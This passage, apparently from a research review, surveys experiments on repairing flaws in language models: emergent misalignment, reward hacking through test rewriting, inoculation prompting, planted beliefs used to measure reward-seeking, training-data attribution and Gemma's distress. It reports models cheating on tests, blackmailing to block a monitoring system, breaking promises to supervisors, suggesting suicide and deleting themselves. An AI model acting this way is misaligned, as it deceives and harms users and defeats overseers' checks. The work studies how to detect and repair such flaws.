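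| Repair | Immediately afterwards | After 2,000 more examples of the flaw | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

All three repairs look good at first, but the differences between them become much larger later. Even training on unrelated reasoning data roughly doubled the rate in each case. The ranking did not fully hold for the smaller Qwen model, where SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new examples of the flaw. If the best method can change between two models with the same planted flaw, a developer has to be cautious about applying a ranking to a natural flaw.

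GRPO failed altogether on Qwen, apparently because nearly all the responses followed the hint and left nothing to compare. The hint still changed 74.8% of answers, and accuracy without hints fell to 25%. After this failed model was trained on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the hint changed only 5.2% of answers, close to the 4.5% for SFT and 4.0% for PEARL after the same training, and accuracy recovered to 51%. The model was already damaged, so this is not a clean test of the baseline, but the improvement from unrelated data suggests that the planted flaw in Qwen was fragile and that differences between methods in repairing it mean less than they appear to.

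Before the flaw was planted, a misleading hint already changed 26.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's answers and 19.8% of Qwen's, so both models had a mild natural version of it. SFT and PEARL brought the rates well below those levels, so they must have weakened some of the natural flaw as well as the planted part. The main experiments did not apply the same repairs to the original models, so they do not directly compare planted flaws with those from ordinary training.

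The second flaw, which has a broad trigger, is emergent misalignment from fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code. The repairs used 500 general safety examples. SFT reduced misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%. After a short round of SFT, GRPO reduced them to 3.2% and PEARL to 1.0%. Without that first round, GRPO reduced them to 0.25% and PEARL to 0.13%.

The repairs differed more when the researchers trained the models on insecure code again. After 18,000 examples, the rate was 14.8% for the model repaired by SFT, 6.3% for GRPO and below 2% for PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning data made almost no difference this time. On the flaw with the narrow trigger, the same model had relapsed almost equally after SFT and GRPO repairs. A developer who compared the two methods only on that flaw would have no reason to prefer reinforcement learning (GRPO), although relapse on the broader flaw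 was less than half as high with GRPO as with SFT.

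## Repair trials on flaws that emerge from experimental training

Training on insecure code made the GPT-OSS model in the PEARL experiment broadly misaligned. Emergent flaws like this one are useful for repair experiments because they fall between planted and naturally occurring flaws. Researchers know what caused the flaw, as they do with a planted one, but nobody designed the form it takes inside the model.

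### How narrow training produces broad misbehaviour

Many kinds of bad data have this effect. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject made a model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. The reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when the team trained it by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong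 answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so the team suspects that training strengthened something the model already had.

One proposed explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens characters, or personas, that the model learned during pretraining by imitating the words of villains, cynics and satirists. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more probable, including strengthening a character who would give it. This also strengthens the character's other habits, so the model starts recommending crimes too.

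To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on the test questions had risen most after fine-tuning, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

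The toxic persona feature was also an early sign of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training data were bad and the model still passed the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models' rates of misaligned answers nearly back to their original levels.

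### How easily the effect reverses

Much simpler training worked about as well as steering, which is an informed repair. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took the GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. After a similarly short round of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, the rate was 0.5%.

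These figures overstate how much the unrelated data repaired. By the end of training, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had suppressed the emergent flaw but left more of the narrow habit that had produced it. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels even after 180 training steps. The team limits its claim to this type of emergent misalignment.

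*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how much such reversals show. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Forty safe examples removed most of the misalignment. The model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, so the repair appeared to protect it from becoming misaligned again.

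The researchers later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching the lengths, they could make the repaired model misaligned again. They conclude that the apparently rapid reversal was largely an artefact of length. The evidence that length explains the repaired model's apparent immunity to misalignment is stronger than the evidence that it explains the speed of the repair, because safe data of matched length still realigned the model.

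The results do not show why length matters. It may matter because long answers contain more words to learn from, so forty long examples amount to more training than forty short ones. Or the model may have learned to write long, careful answers everywhere, much as pirate training replaced a planted insult with a new style. The experiment used one small model and eight test questions, and the OpenAI team used different data, so length may not explain the reversal in GPT-4o. The results are still a reason to match good and bad data on superficial features before crediting a repair to the data's content.

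The choice of test questions can also make an incomplete repair look complete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Its rate of misaligned answers to the usual questions fell almost to zero. When the system prompt required answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure code data, the rate was only 0.41%, but the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

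Diluting the insecure code with ordinary chat hid far more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22.3% of them with the Python prompt. A developer who saw only the first figure would conclude that the ordinary data had prevented the flaw.

Training on a little good data quickly stops emergently misaligned models from giving misaligned answers to standard questions. This doesn't establish that the repair will last, that it covers prompts resembling the data that caused the misalignment, or that the narrow habit learned from that data is gone. Emergent misalignment is also a poor test of informed repair, since training on unrelated health advice removes nearly all of it.

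### How a little cheating grows

Reward hacking can begin with a few bad training examples included by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a number game in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 13, it could answer 2 × 3 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. Because it can edit both files, it can cheat, for instance by changing the target to 12 and answering 2 + 3 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that every answer passes.

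Training rewards the model whenever the test passes. The researchers separately check each answer against the original problem, so they know exactly how often the model cheats. This is rarely possible with natural reward hacking, because the true quality of an answer usually takes a lot of work to judge.

The researchers first trained eight models on the game by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then used SFT to prepare the models that had not cheated, training them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including some in which o4-mini had cheated without being prompted to when it could not find an answer. These made up 1.2% of the data, or roughly 190 examples.

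After supervised fine-tuning, the models still hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to over 96% in Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B. Some models stopped using correct methods they had already learned. Susceptibility varied widely, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all despite the same preparation.

The bad examples also shaped how the models cheated. Qwen2.5 7B almost always rewrote the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the 7B model began writing the expected outputs of visible tests directly into its code. Of its solutions that passed those tests, 3% cheated before training and 38% did afterward.

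This case does not fully fit the definition of an emergent flaw, since the training data contained demonstrations of cheating. But the researchers did not ask for them, and the model cheated on HumanEval in a way it had not learned from the number game. Any developer who trains one model on another's successful answers could introduce the same flaw by accident.

The team tried several remedies on Qwen2.5 7B:

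| Remedy | Cheating | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing cheating examples before SFT | Near zero throughout | Rose to about 78%, the best result |
| Lower reward for cheating | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Mild instruction not to change the tests | Below 20% | Settled near 40% |
| Strict instruction not to change the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |

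The penalty reduces the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 1 − p. Larger penalties worked faster, probably because GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose one of four responses solves the problem, one cheats and two fail. With p = 0.25, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0 and 0, with a mean of about 0.44. The cheat is above average, so training still makes cheating more likely. With p = 0.75, the cheat earns 0.25 and the mean is about 0.31, so training makes cheating less likely. The penalty requires a way to detect cheating during training, which is simple in this game because every cheat changes a file.

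### Keeping learned cheating from spreading

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behaviour, and remove it afterwards. A model that learns to cheat without such an instruction may also become more inclined to break rules in general. The instruction makes cheating consistent with being an obedient assistant, so training is less likely to change the model's broader character.

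In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared this method with two others. Anthropic researchers had found that models can become broadly misaligned when they learn to cheat on programming tasks. To reproduce the effect, Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described possible cheats in the prompt. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time.

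The researchers then scored each model on a range of harmful behaviour. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague to gain a larger role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to do so.

Fixing the loopholes prevented both the cheating and the rise in misalignment. Models trained with inoculation prompting still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had not learned to.

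The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, was meant to achieve the same thing before reinforcement learning began. The researchers trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a legitimate way to help developers find weaknesses. The model appeared to accept this view, since it described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debates and rated its own cheating less harshly. Yet after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five. The ranges do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few runs.

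The documents did influence later learning in another case, where they linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model did not make. Models that learned to cheat then also gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break one from pretraining, such as the link between cheating and villainy. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a much larger set of documents might work better.

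This result also matters for flaws planted with synthetic documents. A model can talk and act as if it holds a planted belief even though the belief does not guide later learning as expected. Repair consists of later learning, so a planted belief may respond to it differently from one acquired in pretraining.

Inoculation prompting can still leave a model misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called the code malicious and evil. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts, including one that told it to seek the truth. The problem was smaller when a model learned from its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time when given the training prompt again if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% of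 the time if another model had. Jose and Stastny note that a separate replication of the Anthropic result found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

All these remedies for reward hacking are preventive. Developers have to filter the data, fix the tests, add the penalty or change the prompt before the model has learned to cheat consistently. The experiments do not show whether any of them would repair a model that already cheats in 96% of its answers. The brief retraining on secure code or health advice, by contrast, was a repair, because the model was already misaligned when the retraining began. A developer who discovers reward hacking in a finished model may have to go back to an earlier version and repeat the training to use the preventive methods.

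### Planted beliefs as a measuring tool

Reward-seeking is a model's tendency to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model looks identical to one that does what its developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. It counts as a natural flaw because nobody had installed it for an experiment, and the researchers planted only the beliefs they used to measure it.

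They trained two copies of each version on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The documents describe what each party wants and never show a model acting on it. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the grader gap as

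gap = rate(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − rate(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

Here the rate is how often the model's code has feature f. The opposing party is necessary because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, decided that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style.

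The gap in the grader's favour grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other parties changed little. The researchers then used documents to plant beliefs about honesty. In a programming task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish. When the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When they claimed the reverse, it broke its promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

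The late version had broken its promise at a rate close to 87% before it read any documents. The rate then dropped to 9%, but the documents may have changed only the model's view of what earns a reward, without repairing its dishonesty. Højmark and colleagues expect the same problem with ordinary repairs. Training against bad behaviour could teach a reward-seeking model what this particular grader rewards and leave the tendency itself in place.

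The researchers first tested the method on planted flaws. They used SFT to train three models, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each model. On three other tests, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers acknowledge that SFT probably taught these models only superficial patterns. Two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks provided a better test. The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other, which matched Redwood's impression that the first had learned to seek reward more thoroughly.

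Planted beliefs succeeded here but failed in *Shallow Beliefs*, where they had a different task. Højmark and colleagues needed the beliefs only to affect the model's next actions, whereas Jose and Stastny needed them to control what the model learned from further training. The o3 result also comes from a single training run, and the team had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no gap in a new model, the reason could be that the model does not seek reward or that it had not adopted the planted beliefs.

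### One procedure with opposite effects

Repairs that work on one emergent flaw can make another worse. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to different forms of the same question, or each time it answers the same question. It uses the model's own outputs or activations as the target, so it needs no correct answers from people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tests seven such methods on 108 models with artificially induced flaws.

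In five of the methods, the model generates new training answers. Another method, activation consistency training, removes a misleading cue's influence by making the model's activations on a prompt with the cue match those on the same prompt without it.

| Flaw | Runs in which it decreased, across all seven methods | Average change with activation consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
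| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

The likely reason is that sycophancy was the more stable behaviour. The sycophantic answers followed a rigid pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely from one answer to the next. Making a model agree with itself reinforces behaviour that is already consistent and disrupts behaviour that varies.

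Some of the benefit had little to do with consistency. Training a model on one of its own ordinary answers to each question, without selecting among them, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points on average, but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

The result for sycophancy also depends on how the flaw arose. Earlier researchers had applied activation consistency training to ordinary models, which were usually honest when the prompt contained no misleading cue. Their own answers were therefore a good target, and training reinforced honesty. The models with induced sycophancy often flattered users even without a cue, and training preserved the flattery. A developer who tested the method only on these models would reject a repair that can work on natural sycophancy.

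### What remains artificial

Emergent flaws resemble natural ones because training determines how far they spread, rather than a researcher's script. The cheating in *Countdown-Code* is especially close to a natural flaw, since another model produced the bad examples unprompted and an ordinary filter let them through. Most of the other experiments made the flaw much more likely than normal training would. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, for example, incorrect tests made cheating the only way to earn a reward, and the prompt described how to cheat.

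Emergent misalignment may depend heavily on artificial data. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text linked to the persona features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions and answers derived from them did. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but none of the broad misalignment that training on bad advice produces.

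The OpenAI team also describes its investigation as fairly easy. They already knew the bad behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and could compare the model with a version from just before a short, narrow fine-tune.

During the same work, the researchers found an unplanned flaw in an internal version of GPT-4o that had been trained to answer every request. The model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who had not raised the subject. Fine-tuning on harmless data had quickly reversed emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning this model on harmless human-written data made these suggestions more common. The two cases used different data, so the comparison is not exact, but it is a reason not to assume that any harmless training will weaken a naturally occurring flaw.

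## Repair of flaws that arose in released models

Outside researchers can rarely test what caused a flaw in a released model, because developers seldom publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints. But Ai2, the research institute that developed OLMo 2, publishes the model's training data, its training recipe and a checkpoint from each stage. Anyone with enough computing power can change the data, rerun a stage and see whether a flaw goes away.

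### Tracing a flaw to its training examples

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri ran this experiment in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The flaw appears when a harmful request comes with a formatting instruction. For example, OLMo 2 7B refuses to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the user added "(no more than 50 words)", the version from before the DPO stage of training still refused, but the version from after it complied in 95% of attempts. Harmful compliance also rose sharply on 120 requests of this kind from a public collection of real conversations, and the effect was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model.

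To find the training examples responsible, the researchers looked for those that differ in the same way as the two models' responses. They had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the DPO model, and only with a formatting instruction, gave a harmful answer. For each request, they ran the DPO model's harmful answer and the earlier model's refusal through the earlier model, and averaged the activations over each response. The behaviour vector b is the mean difference:

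b = average over 150 requests of [a(harmful answer) − a(refusal)]

Here a(·) is a response's average activation. Every DPO example also contains two responses, so it has a difference vector of its own:

d = a(accepted response) − a(rejected response)

They then ranked all the training examples by the cosine similarity between b and d:

cos(b, d) = (b·d) / (|b| |d|)

The cosine similarity is −1 if the vectors point in opposite directions. For example, if b = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the accepted and rejected responses changes d to (−4, −3) and the similarity to −0.96. In the real data, scores ranged from −0.63 to 0.59.

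In the top-ranked examples, the accepted response typically carried out a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Ai2 built these pairs by collecting answers from a pool of 20 language models, having GPT-4o grade them, and accepting the answer with the highest grade. A grader that gives credit for following instructions could easily grade a well-formatted harmful answer above a refusal, which would explain why the flaw depends on a formatting instruction.

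Before changing any data, the researchers added the vector b to the activations of the earlier model. The model began to comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but its responses to the same requests without one hardly changed. The vector therefore captured the trigger as well as the harmful compliance. The researchers then reran the DPO stage on altered versions of its 378,000 examples.

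| Change to the DPO data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those 30,000 | 78% | Slightly more refusals, and a small loss in school mathematics |
| Remove every example involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No clear loss in school mathematics |

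The team compared this ranking with two others. A gradient-based method estimates how far training on each example would push the model towards the harmful answers, and an AI judge scores how much more toxic the accepted response is than the rejected one. The behaviour vector gave the largest reduction when the team removed 30,000 examples, but the other two rankings did better at a few thousand. Once the researchers had built the vector, using it to rank the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

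The 84% is the best of several results, so a developer who had to pick one ranking method in advance might do worse. The researchers used four ranking methods to choose which source models to drop, and each produced a different set of four. The 84% comes from the most effective set, which they found with a variant of their method that compares examples with each of the 150 difference vectors instead of the average.

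Even so, this is strong evidence that informed repair can work on a natural flaw, because the researchers tested the suspected cause by changing it and retraining. Removing 8% of the data eliminated most of the behaviour, though more than a third remained. The method also requires the original data and a checkpoint from before the flaw appeared, so developers can use it but others seldom can.

### Habits that filtering does not remove

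The success in OLMo 2 may depend on the kind of flaw. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried a similar repair on seven behaviours that appear in OLMo 3 7B during SFT, including bolding text, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. To save computing power, they trained a LoRA adapter on a 1% sample of the SFT data, about 25,000 examples. They ranked the examples with several methods, including one adapted from Goodfire's, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

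For every behaviour except refusal, removing the most implicated training examples generally worked no better than removing the same number at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such phrases just as often after the researchers removed the 10% most implicated examples. Deleting the bold markers from the training data did not lower the share of answers with bold text either.

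Training on coding problems alone also produced most of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant character with these habits in an earlier training stage, which included assistant-style data, and that almost any SFT brings the character out. If so, no particular set of SFT examples is responsible. But refusal did not increase after training on code, and it returned when the researchers added the top-ranked examples to the coding data. Specific examples apparently taught the model to refuse, which may be why filtering also worked on OLMo 2, where the flaw is a failure to refuse. The experiment was small, however, and filtering might have more effect in full-scale training.

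The same ranking methods performed much better on an emergent flaw. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which made 18.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing the half of the data that an AI judge ranked highest reduced the misaligned share to zero, compared with 2.7% using a probe's ranking and 13.9% using random removal. The risky advice was easier to identify because it was a distinct block of data with a distinct effect. A developer who tested the methods only on this mixture would greatly overestimate how well they work on habits such as validating feelings.

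### Distress in Gemma 3

Blind retraining can also remove a natural flaw, and sometimes very little of it is needed. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied how Google's Gemma models tend to produce text that resembles emotional distress when a user keeps rejecting their answers. The replies range from apologies to incoherent strings of capitals and sad faces. A judge model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10, and the team counted 5 or more as high. By the eighth turn, over 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B had reached that level, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

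The team traced the problem to post-training, but not to any particular part of it. They gave several models the neutral opening of a reply to continue. High frustration appeared in 6% of continuations from the post-trained Gemma model, 2% from its pretrained version, and none from the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models. Google has not released the post-training data or checkpoints, so the researchers could not look for the cause the way Xiao and Aranguri had.

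Instead, they trained against the visible behaviour. They gave Gemma unsolvable number puzzles along with reassurance, for example that proving a puzzle impossible also counts as a win. Even then, 10.5% of its replies showed high frustration, so the team kept only conversations that were calm throughout. They also deleted the reassurance from the prompts. SFT on 650 of these calm replies, mixed with 500 ordinary examples, did not reduce the distress, and one version slightly increased it. DPO on 280 pairs, each with one of the calm replies as chosen and a frustrated reply as rejected, cut the share of high-frustration replies from 35% to 0.3%.

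All the training data were number puzzles, but the repair also worked on factual questions and everyday requests, with hostile users, and in longer conversations. Soligo and colleagues found no loss in mathematics, science, reasoning or the understanding of emotions. However, the training taught the model to avoid breaking down, not to recover once it had started. When the researchers had the repaired model take over near the end of a reply that was already breaking down, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

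The researchers also checked whether the training had only taught Gemma to stop expressing frustration. They reasoned that a superficial repair would need to change only the late layers, which are closest to the output. Adapters placed only in layers 40 and above had little effect, while adapters in layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as adapters in every layer. They also read emotion words from the activations of the middle layers, using a method based on the model's output step. Signals of emotion were much weaker in the repaired model, even when it processed highly frustrated text that it had not written.

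Both results suggest that the repair changed more than the wording, at least in Gemma. But the team warns against relying on this kind of training in more capable models. Such a model might stop expressing frustration while the internal state continued to affect its behaviour, and developers would lose a useful warning sign. The team would prefer to change the post-training that amplifies the distress.

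### Testing Gemma's repair against ordinary training

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides an untargeted baseline for Gemma's distress, as pirate training did for backdoors. The researchers rejected the model's answers for 20 turns and, in some runs, told it that it could issue a command to delete itself.

Their main repair was consistency training on outputs. They collected points in conversations where Gemma had become frustrated and trained it to respond with the calm answer it would give if the user had just asked the question for the first time. They also tried three methods that make Gemma's internal states, rather than its answers, match the ones it has in an undisturbed conversation. As a baseline, they fine-tuned Gemma on the same number of ordinary instructions.

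| | No repair | Ordinary instructions | Consistency of outputs | Consistency of internal states (three methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High distress at turn 20, everyday requests | 62.4% | 78.4% | 0% | 85–90% |
| High distress at turn 20, mathematics puzzles | 89.3% | 46.7% | 0% | 87–95% |
| Self-deletion, everyday requests | 42% | 18% | 2% | 32–45% |
| Self-deletion, mathematics puzzles | 47% | 9% | 0% | 36–43% |

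Ordinary training considerably reduced self-deletion and halved distress on mathematics puzzles, but it increased distress on everyday requests. This natural flaw was therefore less fragile than many planted ones, though the team tried only one untargeted dataset on one model. The comparison also shows that much of the fall in self-deletion did not depend on the repair's content.

The success of training on calm answers seems to conflict with the failure of SFT in the earlier experiment. A possible explanation is that the earlier team used conversations that were calm throughout, so the model had nothing to recover from, while Gautam and colleagues trained it at the points where it had become frustrated. DPO had also used frustrated replies, as the rejected responses.

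Changing the conversation instead of the model helped only briefly. In a separate account of these experiments, Neil Shah reports rewriting all of Gemma's earlier replies in a calm tone partway through a conversation. After five to seven more rejections, its replies were highly frustrated again. Imitation of its own earlier replies therefore does not fully explain the distress.

The side effects of the repair are less clear. For harmful requests, Gautam and colleagues report a rise from 49% to 87% as more refusals in one table and as more successful attacks in another. Shah treats the figures as refusals, which would make the change an improvement.

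Google's next generation of models largely lacks the flaw. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah put Gemma 4 through the same rejections. Its frustration rose somewhat but stayed far below Gemma 3's, and it never deleted itself. When they replaced its earlier replies with frustrated ones, its new replies returned to calm, whereas Gemma 3's had stayed frustrated. Gemma 4's visible replies became more frustrated than its written reasoning, which remained analytical, although the measurements were noisy. Nobody outside Google knows what changed, or whether the company was trying to fix the problem.

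### Where ordinary sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is harder to trace to one stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it after each training stage in OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, three models with open training recipes. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and a third how often it validates users or accepts their framing when they ask for personal advice.

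By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would have after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the sycophancy was already present after pretraining, when the models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases, more often than their finished versions did. But late stages can matter too. OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions in 82% of cases after preference training and 94% after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

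Yang and colleagues also looked for a sycophancy direction in each model and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The four datasets that activated it most were all SFT datasets. The researchers note that this is only suggestive, since a dataset can activate a direction without strengthening the behaviour. Still, a developer who treated sycophancy like the OLMo 2 flaw and removed suspicious preference pairs would probably leave most of the sycophancy in place.

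### Retraining against sycophancy

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared several ways of retraining ordinary chat models, including Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used multiple-choice questions in which the user says they prefer a wrong answer. In consistency training, they trained the model to match either the outputs or the activations it produces when that remark is removed. The DPO version used the model's answer without the remark as the chosen response and its answer with the remark as the rejected one. The last method was SFT on answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model.

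The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer. Its accuracy on the same questions without the remark is in brackets.

| Repair | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% (61.0%) | 67.8% (81.4%) | 86.0% (90.3%) |
| Consistency of outputs | 61.7% (61.6%) | 79.5% (82.3%) | 89.2% (89.1%) |
| Consistency of activations | 64.0% (58.6%) | 80.1% (83.3%) | 86.7% (87.8%) |
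| DPO | 72.0% (60.9%) | 72.5% (82.9%) | 73.0% (89.6%) |
| SFT on an older model's answers | 61.8% (52.8%) | 73.0% (79.7%) | 81.4% (66.4%) |

Both kinds of consistency training made Gemma 3 27B less sycophantic without reducing its accuracy, although it still followed the user's wrong suggestion about a fifth of the time. Gemini was already fairly resistant and improved by at most 3 points. SFT on the older model's answers made Gemini more sycophantic and lowered its accuracy by 24 points, presumably because it learned to imitate a weaker model.

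DPO was the best method on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini, which it made 13 points more sycophantic. The flaw, the test and the training questions were the same for both models, so even a trial on a natural flaw may not identify the best repair for another model. If repair methods rank differently on planted and natural flaws, researchers need to check whether the rankings differ as much between two natural cases before they attribute the difference to planting.

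### Changing a few components

Other teams have tried to alter only the parts of a model that seem responsible for a flaw. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders and a probe to find the roughly 3% of neurons in Gemma 2 that best predicted sycophancy. They then fine-tuned only those neurons on honest answers to leading questions. The table shows how often the models chose the opinion that matched the user's.

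| Subject | 2B, before | 2B, after | 9B, before | 9B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a reduction on all three subjects, but their figures show that agreement on politics increased in both models. The results for the smaller model are also hard to interpret. Each question has two possible answers, so a rate of 50% could mean that the model has stopped considering the user's opinion or that it now picks the same letter every time. The large reductions may therefore overstate how much the model's judgement improved.

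Steering avoids retraining. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) doubled the activity of ten neurons in Qwen3 4B, which raised the rate at which the model corrected users' false premises from 44% to 72% on 50 new prompts. On a broader set of 200 questions, the gain was only half as large (from 49% to 63%). *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that steering reduced deference in all 30 configurations tested, but deference remained at about 25% even in the best three models.

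*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used ready-made directions for characters such as a sceptic or a judge, and these worked about as well against sycophancy as a direction extracted from sycophantic answers. This weakens the case for diagnosing the flaw in detail, since much of the improvement may come from a general push towards a more critical character. Some settings damaged the model at high strengths, so the researchers had to choose the strength on separate questions.

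### One mechanism or several

The evidence suggests that sycophancy has several mechanisms, although some forms involve relatively few parts of the model. Irpan and colleagues ran a small Gemma model on the same question with and without a user's remark suggesting a wrong answer, then copied activations from the run without the remark into the run with it. Copying them at every layer raised the rate at which the model avoided the wrong answer from 49% to 86%, while copying them at a single layer raised it to only 65%. Gupta and colleagues had reversed most such errors by resetting eight attention heads. In both cases, researchers could largely remove the effect of a suggested answer once they knew exactly which prompt had introduced it.

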